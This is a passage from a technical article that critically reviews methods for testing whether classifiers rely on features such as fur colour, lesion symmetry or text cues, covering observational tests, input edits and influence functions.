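where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Given a reading of 140, though, the probability of diabetes is about 94% for someone who ate 60 grams and 2% for someone who ate 100, because the larger breakfast already explains most of the reading.

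In this case, Martin and Haufe found that Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among the input features, associate a large breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes. They argue that no method based only on observations can remove such errors in general, because observations don't reveal which variables are common effects. An investigator using the label-based test therefore has to know enough about how the labels came about to decide whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features.

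### Causation or information flow?

Reimers and colleagues concluded that if a feature passes the test, it causes the prediction. Two years later, Penzel and colleagues made the narrower claim that the test detects whether information in the feature flows into the prediction, but not whether changing the feature would change the prediction.

The narrower claim fits the Siamese cats better. Fur colour carries information about breed, breed affects the ears, and the ears affect the score, so the score contains some information about colour. But it is still misleading to say that the classifier "uses" this information, because it would give the same scores if someone dyed all the cats.

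Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues describe a real case in which a feature carries information about a network's prediction without being an input to it. They report that two of their cauliflower networks use the diameter of the plant's head, which is what farmers look at. But the plant's leaves cover the head, so it does not appear in the images. A network cannot respond to something that has no effect on the pixels, so these networks must respond to visible signs of growth that accompany a large head. If we could swap in a smaller head without disturbing the leaves, the prediction would stay the same.

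Even the narrower claim is false in the example with the two coins. No information flows from $x_2$ to $P$, since they are independent and the classifier never reads $x_2$. Yet their conditional mutual information given the label is about 0.19 bits. Without causal assumptions, the test shows only that the feature helps to predict the score among examples with the same label.

### Why a non-significant result does not show that a feature is unused

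A test may find no significant dependence because there are too few images. For a simple correlation test with 120 images and a threshold of 0.05, a true correlation of 0.1 produces a significant result only about 19% of the time. In MS COCO, Reimers and colleagues did not detect the use of object area for seven classes, including toasters and hairdryers. Each of those two appears in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 for all classes. They suggest that the classifier may recognise these objects by their surroundings, but with so few images and a threshold of 0.001, the test could easily have missed an effect of area.

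Using more images creates the opposite problem, because even slight confounding by breed or camera distance will make an unused feature count as used. With 10,000 images and a significance threshold of 0.01, a correlation of 0.04 is significant more than nine times in ten, although it accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in the scores.

A feature's effects on individual predictions can also cancel out across a group. Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" for dark animals indoors and light animals outdoors, and "dog" otherwise. If half of the cats of each colour are indoors, the classifier outputs "cat" for half of the dark cats and half of the light ones. Colour and prediction are then independent among cats, so no test of these two variables alone will reveal the effect, however many images are used. Yet changing any one cat's colour would flip its prediction. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues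 mention that the method misses effects on individuals that leave the overall distribution unchanged.

For similar reasons, we should be careful when one classifier gives a significant result and another does not. Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues compared a basic network for a cauliflower harvest task with an adjusted version that reverses the basic network's unreliable predictions, which raised accuracy from 72.41% to 88.14%. They tested eight features on 194 images, using a majority vote of three tests with a significance threshold of 0.01. Both versions used the head diameter and the average brightness of the image, but only the basic one used the recording date. A third network, trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs but not on the harvest task, used none of the eight features.

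The researchers also plotted the scores against the date for each label. The adjusted version's scores still rose with the date, but less steeply, so the adjustment seems to have weakened the association with the date, and the change from "used" to "unused" exaggerates the difference. A direct test of whether the two slopes differ would be more informative. The researchers point out that the plots don't show what would happen to a prediction if someone changed the feature.

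### Skin-lesion classifiers

The test has been applied most extensively to skin cancer. Reimers and colleagues first tested whether an award-winning classifier uses the symmetry of a lesion's shape, which dermatologists consider when looking for melanoma. On the validation images of a 2017 skin-lesion competition, with a threshold of 0.05, they detected use of symmetry for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but not for melanoma (p = 0.632).

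Reimers, Penzel and colleagues then retrained classifiers of the same kind and tested them on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images. All nine melanoma classifiers were judged to use asymmetry and none of the six seborrheic keratosis classifiers were, the reverse of the earlier result. The two studies used different images, tests and exact measures of symmetry, and the earlier p-value of 0.022 would not have met the later threshold of 0.01. At the very least, the first result was not a reliable guide to how this type of classifier works.

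The later study covered 23 outputs: the 15 just mentioned, and the eight class scores of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five networks. The features included the four parts of the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures), and four features that should not influence a diagnosis. By majority vote, these are the numbers of outputs that used each one:

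| Feature | Melanoma (9) | Seborrheic keratosis (6) | Ensemble (8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Colourful patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

(These counts come from the individual test results. The paper's text gives one more output for dermoscopic structures in each of the first two columns.)

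The nine melanoma classifiers use only three network designs, each with three ways of combining the predictions for altered copies of an image. They are therefore not fully independent, and a result that holds for all nine is closer to the evidence we would get from three classifiers.

To check that the method would not count just any feature as used, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues first tested four that should be nearly useless: the lesion's orientation in the image, its symmetry about a randomly chosen axis, the image's number in the archive, and the output of a handwritten-digit classifier applied to the lesion's outline. The majority vote counted only 3 of the 92 combinations of feature and output as used (the paper's text says two). Such checks are a good idea, but they only rule out confounding that would also affect the useless features. Orientation, for example, is unlikely to share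 causes with the rest of the image the way age does.

In these checks, we would expect about one false alarm among 92 combinations at a threshold of 0.01. Among the individual tests, partial correlation gave one significant result, a test based on decision trees gave four, and HSIC gave 12.

The way they applied HSIC may explain this. They subtracted the class averages from the features and the scores and then pooled all the classes, as for partial correlation. Suppose half of the images belong to a class where the remainders of the feature and the score are each $+1$ or $-1$, independently of each other, and the other half belong to a class where both remainders are always 0. The feature and the score are independent within each class. In the pooled data, though, a feature remainder of 0 guarantees a score remainder of 0, and HSIC will detect this dependence even though the correlation is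 zero. Penzel and colleagues later avoided this problem by shuffling the values within each label and using a conditional form of HSIC.

This also matters for the dermoscopic structures, where HSIC was significant for 20 of the 23 outputs and partial correlation for only four. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues suggest that lesions with many structures are harder to classify without looking more like any particular class. This is possible, but the tests would disagree in the same way if the classes differed in how much the structures and the scores vary.

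The researchers see the results for age, skin colour and patches as worrying evidence of bias in the classifiers. But a close-up of skin shows age only indirectly. The researchers measured skin colour from a small square in the top left corner of each image, and this measure also reflects the lighting.

For the colourful patches, they used the first 10,000 images in the ISIC archive. Over 9,000 of these came from a study of moles in children, so an image's source is again a likely confounder. Penzel and Denzler's experiment, which blended patches into images of melanoma, is therefore better evidence that such networks respond to the patches themselves.

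### Conditioning on the other features instead of the label

Chen and Bhatia also try to determine from observations which features affect a prediction, but their analysis leaves out the true label. They prove that a feature is a direct cause of the prediction exactly when the two are dependent given *all* of the classifier's other input features. To prove this, they assume that nothing outside the inputs affects both a feature and the prediction, and that every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring.

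Their criterion gives the right answer in each of the cases that defeated the label-based test:

- Among cats with the same ear measurement, the classifier that scores $0.5c$ gives the same score whatever the colour, so colour is not a direct cause.
- Given $x_1$, the prediction $P = x_1$ is fixed, so the unused coin $x_2$ no longer appears relevant.
- When every cat is dark and every dog is light, some dark and light animals still have the same ear measurement, because that measurement is noisy. The colour-based classifier gives them different scores, so the criterion detects that it uses colour.

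The drawback is that the investigator must measure every input feature and find examples that match on all but one. With 100 other features that each take two values, there are $2^{100}$ combinations to match. Matching photographs is even harder, because no two differ only in the colour of a cat's fur. If the features are continuous, the theorem by Shah and Peters also applies.

Chen and Bhatia reduce the amount of matching with further assumptions. One is weak faithfulness, which requires a direct cause to remain dependent on the prediction whichever other features we condition on. The search can then start with small sets of features and discard any feature that is independent of the prediction given some set. The classifier that combines fur colour with indoor or outdoor surroundings can violate this assumption. If the two features are independent and evenly split, colour on its own is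 independent of the prediction, so the search would discard it straight away. An alternative assumption is that the pattern of independences in the data exactly matches some causal graph, which need not be the true one.

They tested their algorithms on simulated data with 100 variables and 100,000 examples. When both assumptions held, average accuracy was between 93.1% and 96.6% with seven direct causes and between 84.8% and 90.2% with ten. With only the assumption of a matching graph, average accuracy fell from about 87% to 71% as the graphs became denser. If an algorithm returned too many causes, they kept those with the lowest p-values, up to the true number of causes. An investigator with a real classifier wouldn't know that number. The simulations also did not include a trained image classifier.

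Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, take a route that is only partly observational. They replace a feature with a "knockoff", an artificial version that has the same statistical relations to the other features but carries no further information about the label. They then run the same trained model on the original and the altered data and compare the losses:

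$$\mathrm{CPI} = E[L(f, \tilde{z}) - L(f, z)].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $L$ is its loss, $z$ is an original example with its label, and $\tilde{z}$ is the same example with the knockoff. CPI stands for conditional predictive impact. For the classifier that scores $0.5c$, replacing fur colour with a knockoff changes no scores, so the difference is exactly zero, however strongly breed links colour to ears.

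A positive value means that the model predicts better with the real feature than with the knockoff. A value of zero is less informative, because a model may respond to a feature without becoming more accurate. Good knockoffs are also difficult to make, and Watson and Wright cite a proof that no efficient method can make them for every distribution. In a table of patient records, a knockoff changes one column, but in a photograph it would require a new image with different fur, which is the kind of editing the observational test was meant to avoid.

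## What does changing the feature in the input show?

Editing the fur colour in a photograph and running the same classifier again measures the inference effect. Because the investigator sets the colour, this method doesn't need the observational test's assumption that the label captures every common cause of colour and prediction. However, the edit must change nothing else that the classifier responds to.

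### The causal concept effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) addresses explanation methods that mistake a feature associated with a prediction for one the classifier uses. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in a collection of street photographs, but a classifier recognises bicycles without relying on cars. Editing out the cars would barely change its output, yet many methods would still give "car" as an explanation for the prediction "bicycle".

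A concept, in their terms, is a property that people can name, such as the presence of a car. They treat an image $I$ as the product of several concepts and some noise, combined by a generating process $g$. For a classifier $f$ and a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = E_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - E_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)].$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means we set the concept to 1 by intervention and leave the other concepts alone. Without the two $do$ operators, the formula gives the difference between the classifier's average output on images that happen to contain the concept and its average output on images that don't. In the small cat-and-dog model, the ear rule outputs "cat" for 82% of dark animals and 18% of light ones, a difference of 0.64, but the causal concept effect of dark fur is 0.

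Goyal and colleagues tested this on drawings of a single bar, where the class was the bar's orientation and the concept was its colour, red or green. They could recolour each bar exactly, so they knew the true effect of colour. They compared this effect with the simple difference in averages and with the result from TCAV, a popular method that finds a direction that corresponds to a concept in a network's hidden layer. TCAV then reports the share of a class's images whose score for that class would rise with a small step in that direction.

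| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect | Difference in averages | TCAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the network ignores colour. The difference of 0.21 is about what a perfect orientation classifier would produce, since 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal. TCAV's 0.76 is a share of images, so we shouldn't read it as an overestimate of an effect size. But it could still mislead a reader into thinking that colour matters to this network.

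*CEBaB* (2022) makes a similar comparison for language models. Its pairs of texts let researchers compare the actual change in a model's prediction with the change that an explanation method predicts. Most of the methods it covers, which include TCAV, did no better than a simple baseline.

The subscript $g$ matters because the effect depends on how the images are made. Pasting the same cut-out car into every street image is a different intervention from having a car drive through, which would also add a shadow and hide part of the road. The two interventions could affect the same classifier differently.

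### Graded edits

Some properties, such as the shade of an animal's fur, vary by degree rather than being either present or absent. Penzel and Denzler therefore change a property in small steps and record the classifier's output at each one. The images can come from new photographs, purpose-built image processing, or a generative model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction.

The generative models they use start from noise and remove it in stages. At each stage, the model estimates the noise once with the instruction $c$ and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

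$$\bar{e} = e(\varnothing) + s\,[\,e(c) - e(\varnothing)\,].$$

At $s = 1$ this is just the estimate with the instruction, and a larger $s$ exaggerates the instruction's influence. With the instruction "change the fur color to black", raising $s$ produces a series of photographs in which the fur gets darker. (A second setting controls how closely the result must resemble the original.)

If $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the steps and $F(I_{x_i})$ is the classifier's output at step $i$, the score is

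$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\nabla_x F(I_{x_i})\right|,$$

where the slope $\nabla_x F$ at each step comes from the outputs at neighbouring steps. A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by one percentage point per step on average.

The absolute value keeps rises and falls in the output from cancelling out. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person whose hair changes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might predict "old" for grey hair but not for white, which is a fashionable dye colour. If its outputs for "old" over five steps were 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, comparing only the first and last images would show no effect, but the score would be 0.24.

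Random fluctuations also produce a positive score, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs among the steps 10,000 times, recompute the score each time, and check whether the original score is unusual at a significance level of 0.01. When the output changes smoothly, shuffling creates larger jumps between neighbouring values, so the original score is unusually low compared with the shuffled scores.

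The p-value doesn't depend on the overall scale of the output changes, because dividing them all by 100 would also divide the observed score and every shuffled score by 100. The test detects whether the output follows the order of the steps, even if the output changes only slightly. This explains why Penzel and Denzler found a significant response to background brightness with a score of only 0.00006.

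### Cats, dogs and fur colour

For their cat-and-dog experiment, they sorted the photographs by asking a vision-language model whether each animal had dark fur. The three training sets contained all 8,005 training photographs, the 3,881 that showed dark cats or light dogs, and the 4,124 that showed light cats or dark dogs. These are the networks' accuracies on three matching test sets:

| Training photographs | All test photographs | Dark cats, light dogs | Light cats, dark dogs |
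| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 90.71% | 92.52% | 89.22% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 69.40% | 93.92% | 45.78% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 70.93% | 48.45% | 92.75% |

Reversing the colours lowered the two biased networks' accuracy by 44 to 48 percentage points. A classifier that used only fur colour would have scored close to 0% on the reversed photographs, so these networks probably also used other features of the animals.

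Darkening a light dog's fur flipped the predictions of the two biased networks but not those of the unbiased network, which was trained on all photographs. Yet the unbiased network's score of 0.0099 was close to the biased networks' scores of 0.0109 and 0.0110.

The number of steps helps explain this. The edits went from $s = 1.05$ to $s = 14.7$ in steps of 0.15, which is 91 steps. If the score measures change per step, as its definition implies, the outputs of the two biased networks moved by totals of about 0.99 and 1.00, as we would expect from a single swing from near certainty in one species to near certainty in the other. The unbiased network's output moved by a total of about 0.90, but its score for "cat" never passed 0.5, so the output must have gone both up and down, with both movements adding to the total. The average slope doesn't show whether a prediction flips, because that depends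 on where the output starts and whether it crosses the threshold.

One photograph is also a small sample. Penzel and Denzler repeated the edit on ten light dogs, and lightened the fur of ten dark cats. They averaged the outputs over each set of ten before computing the score:

| Training photographs | One dog, darkened | Ten dogs, darkened | Ten cats, lightened | Prediction flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
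| All | 0.0099 | 0.0060 | 0.0064 | no |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.0086 | 0.0121 | yes |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.0089 | 0.0108 | yes |

Here the biased networks' scores are about 1.4 to 1.9 times the unbiased network's, a much clearer difference than in the first photograph. But averaging turns sharp flips into a gentle slope, because the same setting of $s$ darkens some animals sooner than others, so the flips happen at different steps.

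It is less clear why the unbiased network responded to fur colour at all. Darker fur raised its score for "cat", which fits its slightly better accuracy on dark cats and light dogs. But 43.5% of the cats in its training set were dark, compared with 46.5% of the dogs, so dark fur was weak evidence for a dog. Perhaps classifying fur only as dark or not dark misses differences in shade between the species, or perhaps the edit changed something besides colour.

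### Colourful patches and rotating toys

In the biased training data for the skin-lesion networks, colourful patches appeared only next to benign moles. Penzel and Denzler added patches to ten melanoma images that the networks trained on this data had classified correctly. The average prediction changed from melanoma to benign for each of the three convolutional networks, but stayed at melanoma for the fourth network, a vision transformer. The transformer's score was 0.00208, compared with 0.00495 to 0.00531 for the other three.

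Four networks trained on everyday photographs, but not yet on skin lesions, also responded to the patches. Their scores were 0.00062 to 0.00129, compared with 0.00001 to 0.00061 for the same designs trained on skin images without patches. A response to a patch therefore doesn't prove that the network learned an association between patches and benign moles. The direction of the change and the comparison with the unbiased networks are better evidence that it did.

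The third experiment used real photographs, so editing software could not have introduced errors. Penzel and Denzler placed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed each through a full turn. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a written description, to compare each photograph with ten descriptions of each animal. The match changed significantly with the angle for every toy, although CLIP always identified the right animal. The stegosaurus matched its descriptions best from the side.

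Turning a toy also changes which parts of it the camera sees. Penzel and Denzler suspect that the position of the giraffe's head mattered. If so, the experiment measured the effect of the head being visible as well as that of orientation, even though nobody edited the images.

### Editing text to remove a cue

All these experiments start with a property someone has thought of. *UNMASK* also automates the choice of property for text classifiers. Its main test case is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

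The language model GPT-4o first reads batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes cues, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, and writes each as a line of code that is true or false for any text. For MNLI, it produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed. The pipeline then kept ten of the cues whose association with a label held up in two separate parts of the data.

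The next stage uses real texts that contain the cue but don't have the label it usually accompanies. A cue passes if the classifier predicts that label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue. All ten cues passed for both classifiers, which were built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. All ten cues in a second collection, of toxic and non-toxic online comments, also passed. This stage therefore didn't narrow the list. Texts with and without a cue may also differ in other ways.

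In the final stage, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and a different language model checks the label. A cue counts as used if removing it lowers the average probability of its usual label by more than three percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01. For BERT nine of the ten MNLI cues met this standard, and for RoBERTa six did. Five of them show the range:

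| Cue | Usual label | Text pairs | Average change for BERT (points) | Counted as used by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences share more than two words | implies | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neither | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradicts | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradicts | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
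| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradicts | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

BERT may well use the cue in the bottom row. This cue had the highest odds ratio of the ten (10.01), so *UNMASK* presents its result as evidence that a classifier may ignore even a strong association. But the average change for this cue is almost the same as for negation words, which had about 16 times as many text pairs. By *UNMASK*'s own calculation, the test on this cue's 27 pairs had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

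*UNMASK* found many words associated with positive or negative film reviews, such as "superb" and "stupid". It tested 13 cues built from such words on two collections of reviews, and none met the standard. This shows that BERT doesn't depend on any one of these sets of words. It could still rely heavily on sentiment words as a whole, because an edit that removes "superb" from a positive review and keeps the review positive has to leave other signs of approval in the text.

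### When an edit changes several features

If several known cues occur in the same text, *UNMASK* normally removes them together and attributes the whole change in the prediction to each cue. On the online comments, all ten cues counted as used under this rule. When a stricter version removed one cue at a time and kept the others, interjections no longer counted as used for BERT (p = 0.068).

Features that can occur separately allow this kind of correction, but the symmetry of a skin lesion doesn't. Imagine a lesion whose left half is a half-disc with a radius of 3 mm and whose right half is a half-disc with a radius of 4 mm. Its area is 39.3 mm² and its border is 24.0 mm long. Several edits would make it symmetric:

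| Edit | Area (mm²) | Border (mm) | What else changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror the left half | 28.3 | 18.8 | area and border |
| Mirror the right half | 50.3 | 25.1 | area and border |
| Replace with a disc of equal area | 39.3 | 22.2 | border |
| Replace with a disc of equal border length | 45.8 | 24.0 | area |
| Replace with an ellipse matching both | 39.3 | 24.0 | elongation |

The ellipse would be almost twice as long as it is wide. If the classifier responds to elongation, this edit replaces one unwanted change with another. The colours and structures inside the lesion also have to change, because the old pattern no longer fits the new outline.

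For a classifier whose score is linear in symmetry $X$, area $A$ and border length $B$, the change we measure is

$$\Delta P = w_X\,\Delta X + w_A\,\Delta A + w_B\,\Delta B.$$

A single edit gives one equation with three unknown weights, so using several edits can help. The two mirrored versions change the area by equal and opposite amounts, so averaging their effects cancels the area term. The border term remains, because the average border of the two versions is 22.0 mm instead of 24.0 mm. Real classifiers are not linear, so even the area term might not cancel exactly.

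The observational test can handle abstract features such as symmetry without any edit, which the group to which Reimers belongs considers its main advantage.

Investigators can also create images in which they control symmetry from the start. In *Facing Asymmetry* (2024), Büchner, Penzel and colleagues used synthetic interventions to study classifiers that recognise facial expressions, and reported a causal link between facial symmetry and the classifiers' outputs. Synthetic images give better control, but classifiers trained on real photographs may behave differently on them. Penzel and Denzler edit real inputs partly to avoid this mismatch.

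Even simple edits can change more than the intended feature. When Penzel and Denzler asked the editing model to darken or brighten the background and leave the fur unchanged, it sometimes changed the animal more than the background, and once replaced the animal with a different subject. They switched to ordinary image processing that darkened or brightened the outer parts of the picture. The strongest edits then flipped some predictions, even for the unbiased network, possibly because they also affected the animal.

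The results of these edits also conflicted with those of the observational test. By majority vote across three versions of that test, only the two biased networks used the background. But on the edited photographs of ten dogs, the unbiased network had the highest score, at 0.0029, compared with 0.0002 and 0.0019 for the biased networks. The observational test measured the brightness of the four corner pixels, while the edits changed everything near the edges. Neither result reliably shows which networks respond to the background alone.

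### Checking the edits

A person can check the edits by inspecting the edited inputs. A reviewer examined 100 of the edited texts that *UNMASK* had accepted and found that 94 kept their correct label and 98 no longer contained the cue. Some failures were subtle, such as replacing "never" with "rarely". An edit can also keep the correct label but change other parts of the text. Inspecting images can miss changes that matter, because a network may respond to fine textures or compression marks that a person wouldn't notice.

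Control edits can catch some of these problems. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of coloured digits that differ in one concept, and proposed two tests to check it. The first changes the digit, which should have a large effect on a digit classifier. They measured an effect of 0.152, on a scale where a complete switch from one digit to another gives 0.2. The second adds a meaningless mark to a random half of the images, which should have no effect. They measured 0.003. They point out that failing a test suggests the estimates are wrong, but passing doesn't prove them right. For example, a generative model that adds a few cars whenever it adds a bicycle could pass both tests.

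Where researchers know the true effect, they can run a stronger check by comparing the generative model's estimate with it. For the bars, Goyal and colleagues tried two versions of their method. The first generated both images of each pair from scratch, and the second reconstructed a real image with the opposite colour. When 99% of horizontal and 1% of vertical bars were red, the true effect was 0.58, and the first version estimated 0.59 and the second 0.30. When 99% of horizontal and 50% of vertical bars were red, the true effect was 0.39, and the estimates were 0.44 and 0.04 respectively. Someone who saw only the 0.04 estimate would have concluded that the network hardly used colour. A small measured effect may mean that the edit was poor, so it helps to confirm that the edit changed the intended property before concluding that the classifier ignores it.

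The true effect is unknown for photographs of faces, so Goyal and colleagues used a second generative model as the reference for blond hair. The estimates were mostly close to it. In one biased setting, the reference was 0.523 and the two estimates were 0.585 and 0.513. This agreement is encouraging, but both models learned from photographs, and if blond hair tends to occur with make-up, both might add make-up along with the hair colour.

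Comparing networks on the same edits, as in the two-by-two design, removes the effect of artefacts that influence all the networks equally. A biased network may still be more sensitive to a particular artefact, such as darkened eyes when the editing model darkens a dog's fur.

### One photograph and the average

Even a perfect edit shows only how the classifier responds to the particular inputs edited. Penzel and Denzler trained networks to separate young from old faces and, after every pass through the training data, tested how the networks responded when one young person's hair was made greyer. A DenseNet that started from pre-trained weights changed its prediction at 86 of 101 checkpoints. The same edit on a second young person, who wore visible make-up, had very little effect on any of the eight network designs. Penzel and Denzler suggest that other signs of youth, such as make-up, outweighed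 the hair.

The shape of the output function alone can cause such differences. If a network uses the logistic function to turn an internal score into a probability, lowering that score by 2 takes a confident prediction from 0.98 to 0.88 and a less confident one from 0.73 to 0.27. The edit lowers both photographs' scores by the same amount, but only the second prediction flips.

The average can also be small when the effect is large in every photograph. For the earlier classifier that outputs "cat" for dark animals indoors and light animals outdoors, changing the fur between dark and light flips every prediction, but the causal concept effect of dark fur is 0 if half of the photographs come from each setting. If 90% come from indoors, the effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the same classifier.

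Averaging the absolute changes instead would give 1 in both cases. But random changes caused by imperfect edits would no longer cancel, so a classifier that ignores colour could also get a positive value. Reporting the individual changes alongside the average avoids having to choose. It would also clarify *UNMASK*'s results, since an average drop of 15 points could mean a drop of 15 points in every text or 75 points in a fifth of them.

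## What does changing the data, the training objective or the weights show?

To study the training route, an investigator has to intervene on the chain $TS \to W \to P$ before the prediction. Changing the training set shows what particular examples contributed to the classifier. Changing the training function's settings or loss shows how the same examples can produce a different classifier. Changing some of the weights after training and keeping the rest shows which part of the network makes it rely on a feature.

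### Removing, rebalancing and relabelling examples

The developer's 1,000 photographs show 450 dark cats, 50 light cats, 450 light dogs and 50 dark dogs. If an investigator removes every dark animal and retrains the classifier, the new training set has 50 cats and 450 dogs, so the classifier also learns that nine animals in ten are dogs. Any change in its predictions then combines the effect of removing the colour association with the effect of changing the ratio of cats to dogs.

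Keeping only 50 animals of each kind removes the association and preserves the ratio, but leaves only 200 photographs. A fair comparison needs a second network trained on a set of 200 photographs that still has the association. Weighting the rare combinations more heavily avoids discarding data, but the network may memorise the 50 light cats.

Relabelling can also make light fur evidence for "cat" within each species. If the investigator relabels 200 dark cats as dogs and 200 light dogs as cats, half of the animals of each colour carry each label, so colour alone no longer predicts the label. But all of the light cats are still labelled "cat", compared with 56% of the dark cats, and 44% of the light dogs are labelled "cat", compared with none of the dark dogs. Least squares therefore gives colour a weight of −0.118, alongside 0.147 for ears. Recolouring the photographs, where feasible, avoids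 all these problems.

In *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) trained networks on real cat and dog photographs with eleven colour balances. Every training set had 2,469 images, and they measured accuracy on a separate test set without the imposed bias. Accuracy was 62.7% with only dark cats and light dogs in training, 80.0% when a tenth of each species had the other colour, and 85.9% with equal numbers of each colour. Changing the colour of a tenth of each species therefore recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost relative to balanced training. These are averages over three training runs, and the training sets contained different photographs, so differences in breed could account for some of the smaller changes.

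Removing examples that carry a feature shows only what those examples added to what the model could learn from the rest. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a language model's training text. The model still learned the construction, apparently from related phrases. Similarly, if most cats in a photo collection are both dark and photographed indoors, removing the link between colour and species may change few predictions because the network can use the background instead.

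### Influence functions

Retraining once for each of 1,000 photographs would take 1,000 training runs, and more to average out the randomness of training. An influence function estimates the results from a single trained model. Let $L(z, w)$ be the loss on example $z$ with weights $w$, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The influence of a training example $z$ on a test example $z'$ is

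$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_w L(z', w)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L(z, w).$$

If training has reached a minimum, the gradients of the $n$ training examples add up to zero. Removing $z$ upsets this balance, and the weights have to move to a new minimum. The Hessian describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, so its inverse gives the approximate shift:

$$\Delta w \approx \tfrac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_w L(z, w).$$

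Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the change in that loss, about $\mathcal{I}(z, z')/n$. A positive value means that removing the example would increase the loss on $z'$.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a true minimum and curves upwards in every direction around it. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that neural networks usually violate both conditions, because their loss surfaces have flat or downward-curving directions and developers rarely train them to convergence. With the usual corrections to the Hessian, the formula no longer estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining.

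For a large network, even storing the Hessian is impractical. Some attribution methods ignore it and compare the two gradients directly, and others approximate it, either from the training gradients or layer by layer.

### One example and a feature that many examples share

The least-squares classifier has a proper minimum and a known Hessian, so the formula should work best on it. For $r = 0.8$, a light cat with an ear measurement of 1 receives a score of −0.324. Replacing the test loss in the formula with this score gives an estimate of how much removing each training photograph would change the score. On average, removing a dark cat or light dog raises the score by 0.0005, and removing a light cat or dark dog lowers it by 0.0041.

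A list of the most influential photographs would therefore contain mostly exceptions, which reduced the classifier's reliance on colour. The typical photographs that created the association each have about a ninth as much influence, and their combined effect is large only because there are 900 of them.

To estimate the effect of removing a group, attribution methods usually add up the attribution scores of its members. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) notes that, for influence functions, this follows from the first-order approximation. If we remove 400 dark cats and 400 light dogs, so that colour and species are no longer associated, the attribution scores add up to a predicted increase of 0.367 in the light cat's score. Retraining raises it by 0.824, from −0.324 to 0.5. Even in this simple model, the estimate is less than half the true effect, because it uses the Hessian of the full dataset,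 in which ears and colour are correlated. The removal leaves them uncorrelated and raises the share of exceptions from a tenth of the examples to half.

The approximation is also comparatively inaccurate in models with many weights, according to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), which proposes a rescaled version as a replacement.

Researchers often measure the accuracy of an attribution method with the linear datamodeling score, defined in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). They train models on many random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the models' outputs. A high correlation means the sums rank the subsets in nearly the same order as the outputs do.

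Retrained models are a noisy standard for checking predicted effects because results vary between training runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) therefore defines the effect of removing one example as an average over the randomness of training. In a small network trained on data about concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples until they averaged over a very large number of random seeds. The effects were real but much smaller than the differences between training runs.

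This score is also a weak test for our purpose, because random subsets hardly change the association between a feature and the label. If we repeatedly draw half of the 1,000 cat and dog photographs, the correlation between colour and species stays between about 0.76 and 0.84 in 95% of draws. A method could predict the effects of these small changes accurately and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing the association. A better test would use subsets chosen to differ in how strongly colour correlates with species.

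### Do influential examples contain the relevant feature?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions against retraining on filtered text. They used GPT-2-type language models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, they trained one model on all the text and another only on the sentences without the property.

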